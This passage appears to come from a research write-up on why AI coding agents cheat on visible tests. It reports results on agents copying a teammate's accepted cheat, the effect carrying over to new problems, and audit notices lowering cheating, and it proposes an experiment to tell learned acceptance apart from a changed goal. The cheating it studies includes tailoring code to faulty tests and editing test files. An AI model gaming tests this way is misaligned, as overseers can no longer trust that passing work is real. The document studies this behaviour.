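Whether the record counts as history depends on how the state is defined. The record was a file in the agent's working directory, so if the state is the whole directory, a reward that depends on the record is Markovian. The state could instead be defined as only the instructions, the problem, the tests and the agent's own code, which determine whether a submission will pass the visible tests regardless of what teammates did earlier. With that definition, the choices of all three models in the table depend on history.

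With 78 GPT-5.6 Luna agents in each condition, a model with a separate cheating probability for each record fits about 29 nats better than a model with one probability. The BIC penalty for the extra parameter is 2.5 nats. But as in the corridor, the better fit doesn't show why the past matters.

One explanation is that the agent's goal is always to submit work that the system accepts, and it uses the record as evidence of what the system accepts. Alternatively, its goal may depend on history, changing from following the rule to passing the visible tests once the system accepts a teammate's cheat. A two-node reward machine could represent this change, with the accepted cheat as the label that triggers the move between nodes.

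Vaid's results show that information about acceptance affects cheating. Of 68 lone agents who read only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, though they had seen no cheating before. Of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement, 4 cheated. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%.

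Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a working method. Both ideas fit an agent with a constant goal. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Learning a method from the cheats could help explain why rejection did not stop the cheating. A history-dependent goal could also explain it, if seeing the rule broken were enough to change what the agent valued.

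The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Either knowledge of what the system accepts or a changed goal could persist throughout a conversation, so either could explain the carryover.

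### Separating a learned rule from a changed goal

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the record while keeping the agents' beliefs about acceptance and permission the same. Every agent would first see the same working cheat as code with no named author, so that none would learn a new method from the record. Half the agents would then see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and the other half would see an empty record.

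Each agent would also read a notice about its own submission. For half the agents in each group, the notice would say that the checker and the project lead will accept code tailored to the faulty test. For the others, it would say that they will reject it. The two explanations predict different results:

| Notice | Record | Wants accepted work | Follows the rule until a cheat is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
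| Cheats will be rejected | Empty | rarely cheats | rarely cheats |
| Cheats will be rejected | Accepted cheat | rarely cheats | often cheats |
| Cheats will be accepted | Empty | often cheats | rarely cheats |
| Cheats will be accepted | Accepted cheat | often cheats | often cheats |

If the agents have only learned what is accepted, how often they cheat should depend on the notice, whereas if their goal depends on history in the way described, how often they cheat should depend on the record. Real agents might respond to both, in which case the experiment would measure the size of each effect.

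The comparison works only if the agents believe the notice. To check this, the experimenter could copy each agent's conversation before it submits its code and ask the agent in the copy which solutions it expects the checker and the project lead to accept. The original agent would never see the question. If agents with different records gave different answers, the notice would not have given them the same beliefs.

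An agent might also follow the record because it imitates its teammates, without any goal of passing the tests. An experimenter could check this by blocking the teammate's method and leaving another way to cheat, such as editing the test file. An agent that now had the goal of passing the tests would have a reason to edit the file, while one that could only imitate its teammate would have no example to follow.
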